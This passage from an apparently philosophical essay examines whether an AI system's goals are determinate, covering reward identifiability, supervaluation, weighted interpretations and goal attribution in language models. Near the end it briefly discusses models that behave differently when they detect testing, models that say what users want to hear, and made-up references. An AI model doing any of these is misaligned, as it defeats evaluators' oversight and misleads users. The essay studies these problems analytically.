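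for all rewards R₁ and R₂. The data may fit an enormous number of rewards, but this is harmless if all of them give the same answer.

How many rewards fit an agent's behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour. If the agent always takes a best action, we learn which actions are best but not by how much. We can learn more if it sometimes makes mistakes. In one standard model, the difference in value between two actions, measured in suitable units, is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the agent chooses them. If it chooses one nine times as often as the other, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we still learn only differences in value, and that without further assumptions we can't determine an agent's reward, beliefs and discount rate together from its behaviour. The beliefs are easier to work out if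 we already know the reward, as with a player who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that rewards can agree completely in one environment and disagree in another. Suppose the garden network has learned that opening the gate lets a rabbit out half the time and lets one in the other half. On one goal, a rabbit going out is worth 2 and a rabbit coming in is worth 0. On another, they are worth −8 and 10. The average value of opening the gate is the same:

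0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 10 = 1

If leaving the gate shut is worth 0.5, the network opens it on either goal. Then someone fits a new gate that only lets rabbits in. Opening it is now worth 0 on the first goal and 10 on the second, so the network should leave it shut if it has the first goal and open it if it has the second. "Its goal favours opening the gate" was supertrue of the old gate but is neither supertrue nor superfalse of the new one. More generally, wherever the results of an action change, the rewards that fit the old data can give that action any value.

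Skalse and colleagues assume that there is a true reward that the data don't reveal, so their theorems are primarily about ignorance. They apply to indeterminacy only if the data include every fact that fixes content. In the example, the data leave out what the network would do if it learned about the new gate, and that fact may rule out one of the goals.

A goal attribution can remain useful for predictions even if it fails outside a certain range, much as Newton's "mass" works well at low speeds, where relativistic mass and proper mass are almost equal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to learning what other players want. It looks for a reward that roughly preserves the players' best responses, without trying to find their exact reward. In some games, observing the players follow one fixed pair of policies doesn't reveal enough to find even this approximate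 reward.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define predictability in a way that is very close to supervaluation. They assume an observer knows what an AI is trying to maximise but not its world model, which is its picture of what causes what. The AI is strongly predictable in a new situation if the same choice is best on every world model that fits the observations. It is weakly predictable if at least one choice is not best on any of them.

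Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and the patients' blood pressure. Doctors then use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two world models fit all the observer's earlier observations but favour different treatments for these new patients. For each treatment, Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest value the AI could place on it relative to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The results are −0.4 for one and −0.8 for the other. The observations therefore narrow down the AI's preferences but don't settle which treatment it prefers.

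They also prove that behaviour alone can't show how harmful an AI believes its own decisions to be. Two world models could agree about every action in a certain range while only one of them represents the action as hurting someone. So an observer who calls a goal harmless should say whether the claim is about what the system will do or about what it thinks it is doing.

### Accepting what holds on most interpretations

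Supertruth may seem too strict a standard. In 1975 the logician Hans Kamp proposed weighting the ways of making vague language precise, so that sentences could be true to different degrees. One could likewise weight a network's admissible interpretations and accept any claim that holds on most of them by weight.

This rule can lead us to accept claims that can't all be true. Suppose the garden network has three admissible goals with equal weights: to keep out rabbits and cats, rabbits and birds, or cats and birds. "It aims to keep out rabbits" is true on two of the three interpretations, as are the corresponding claims about cats and birds. We would accept all three claims, although on no interpretation does the network aim to keep out all three kinds of animal. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. With a hundred kinds of animal and a hundred equally weighted goals, each omitting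 a different kind, every one of the hundred claims is true on 99% of the interpretations, but no interpretation makes them all true.

A second objection is that the weights are arbitrary. If "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are the only two candidates, equal weighting gives each a half. But if we divide the second into "reach the wall" and "go as far right as possible", the weight of "reach the coin" falls to a third, even though nothing about the agent has changed. Equal weighting is even less helpful for the rewards that differ by Φ, because we can't spread weight equally over infinitely many unrelated possibilities.

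We could weight readings by simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann's useless readings would get a lot of weight, and a reward and its negative would get similar weights. The weights also depend on the language used to measure simplicity, since for any reading, someone could invent a language that describes it with a single symbol. Langosco and colleagues, who use weights over objectives to define a misdirected goal, say that useful weights are generally hard to define.

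Some weights have a better basis. The agent in the maze went for the yellow gem in 89% of the trials, which measures how well "find the yellow thing" fits its behavior. But the percentage depends on which mazes the researchers used, and it might have been different with another mixture.

Weights make more sense as a measure of ignorance. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) starts with a probability distribution over the rewards that a language model might be following and updates it using pairs of the model's answers, one better than the other. The more spread out the distribution remains, the more the evidence leaves open. A probability of 0.95 is how confident we should be in a reward if one of them is correct, but it is unclear what the other 0.05 is a probability of if there is no fact about which is correct.

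Accepting what holds on most interpretations is also a bad way to class a goal as harmless. If 19 candidate interpretations are harmless and one is disastrous, most support "harmless", but it would be reckless for an engineer to stop there. Supertruth is stricter and requires a claim to hold on every admissible interpretation, so the one disastrous candidate is enough to prevent "the goal is harmless" from being supertrue.

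### What a language model wants

Goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants. An observer who can guess an animal's desires can work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. When the model only talks, it may be impossible to check its words against its actions.

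Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models do have goals. They think we should take ordinary observations at face value, such as that ChatGPT is trying to answer a question. To explain how a model could have acquired its goals, they compare training with evolution, as Goldstein and Levinstein do. People wrote most of the training text to say something true, so a model that learns to produce similar text can end up aiming at truth.

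The coin problem arises here too. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, thinks that such models aim at plausibility and not at truth. Most plausible sentences in the training text were presumably also true, so the two goals would rarely have favored different sentences. When a model invents a convincing reference to a book that doesn't exist, it has made a mistake if it aims at truth but succeeded if it aims at plausibility. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also say false things and we still think that they aim at truth. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that errors show the absence of a goal, but it doesn't show which of the two goals the model has, because both fit a model that is usually right and sometimes makes things up.

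An observer may not need to decide whether the system's goal is to give true answers or plausible ones. The prediction "It will give the right capital of France" is safe either way, because the true answer is also the most plausible one. The prediction "It will warn me when it doesn't know" is much less safe, because a confident made-up answer may be more plausible than an admission of ignorance.

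Cappelen and Dever discuss three objections, mainly to the idea that a model's life can go well or badly according to whether it achieves its goals:

- *Engineers have only trained the model to act in certain ways, and nothing changes for it when it fails.* They answer that a goal is no less real for being the product of training. They add that a person's projects can succeed or fail after the person's death, when nothing changes for that person either.
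- *The goals belong to the trainers.* They answer that a model can choose some of its own goals. For example, if someone asks it to decide whether to win or lose from a given chess position, it can choose one and play accordingly. Children also get many of their goals from their parents.
- *If the wellbeing of models counted, billions of copies could outweigh people.* They answer that a model's wellbeing might count for very little.

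The first two replies seem right, but showing that a model has a goal doesn't show which goal it has. Asking the model doesn't settle this either. When Cappelen and Dever asked Claude what it wanted, its answers included understanding its users and being helpful within ethical limits. A model that only aimed to say what users like to hear could have given the same answers. According to interpretationism, the theory that Lederman and Mahowald examine, the model has whichever of these goals better explains its behaviour as a whole.

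*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of tests may not identify a model's objectives, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in ordinary use. The evaluators' problem is again ignorance rather than indeterminacy, since there is a fact about what the model would do when it thinks it isn't being tested.

Cappelen and Dever also suggest that AI systems could have contents that no human language can express. An automated description of one neuron in GPT-2 XL gave "truth, skin, or sun", and they wonder whether the neuron's real content is something we have no word for. If a system's goal had such a content, nobody could put the goal into words. An observer might still predict the system's choices in familiar situations. But to class the goal as harmless, the observer would need some reason to think that the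 candidate contents nobody can describe are harmless too.
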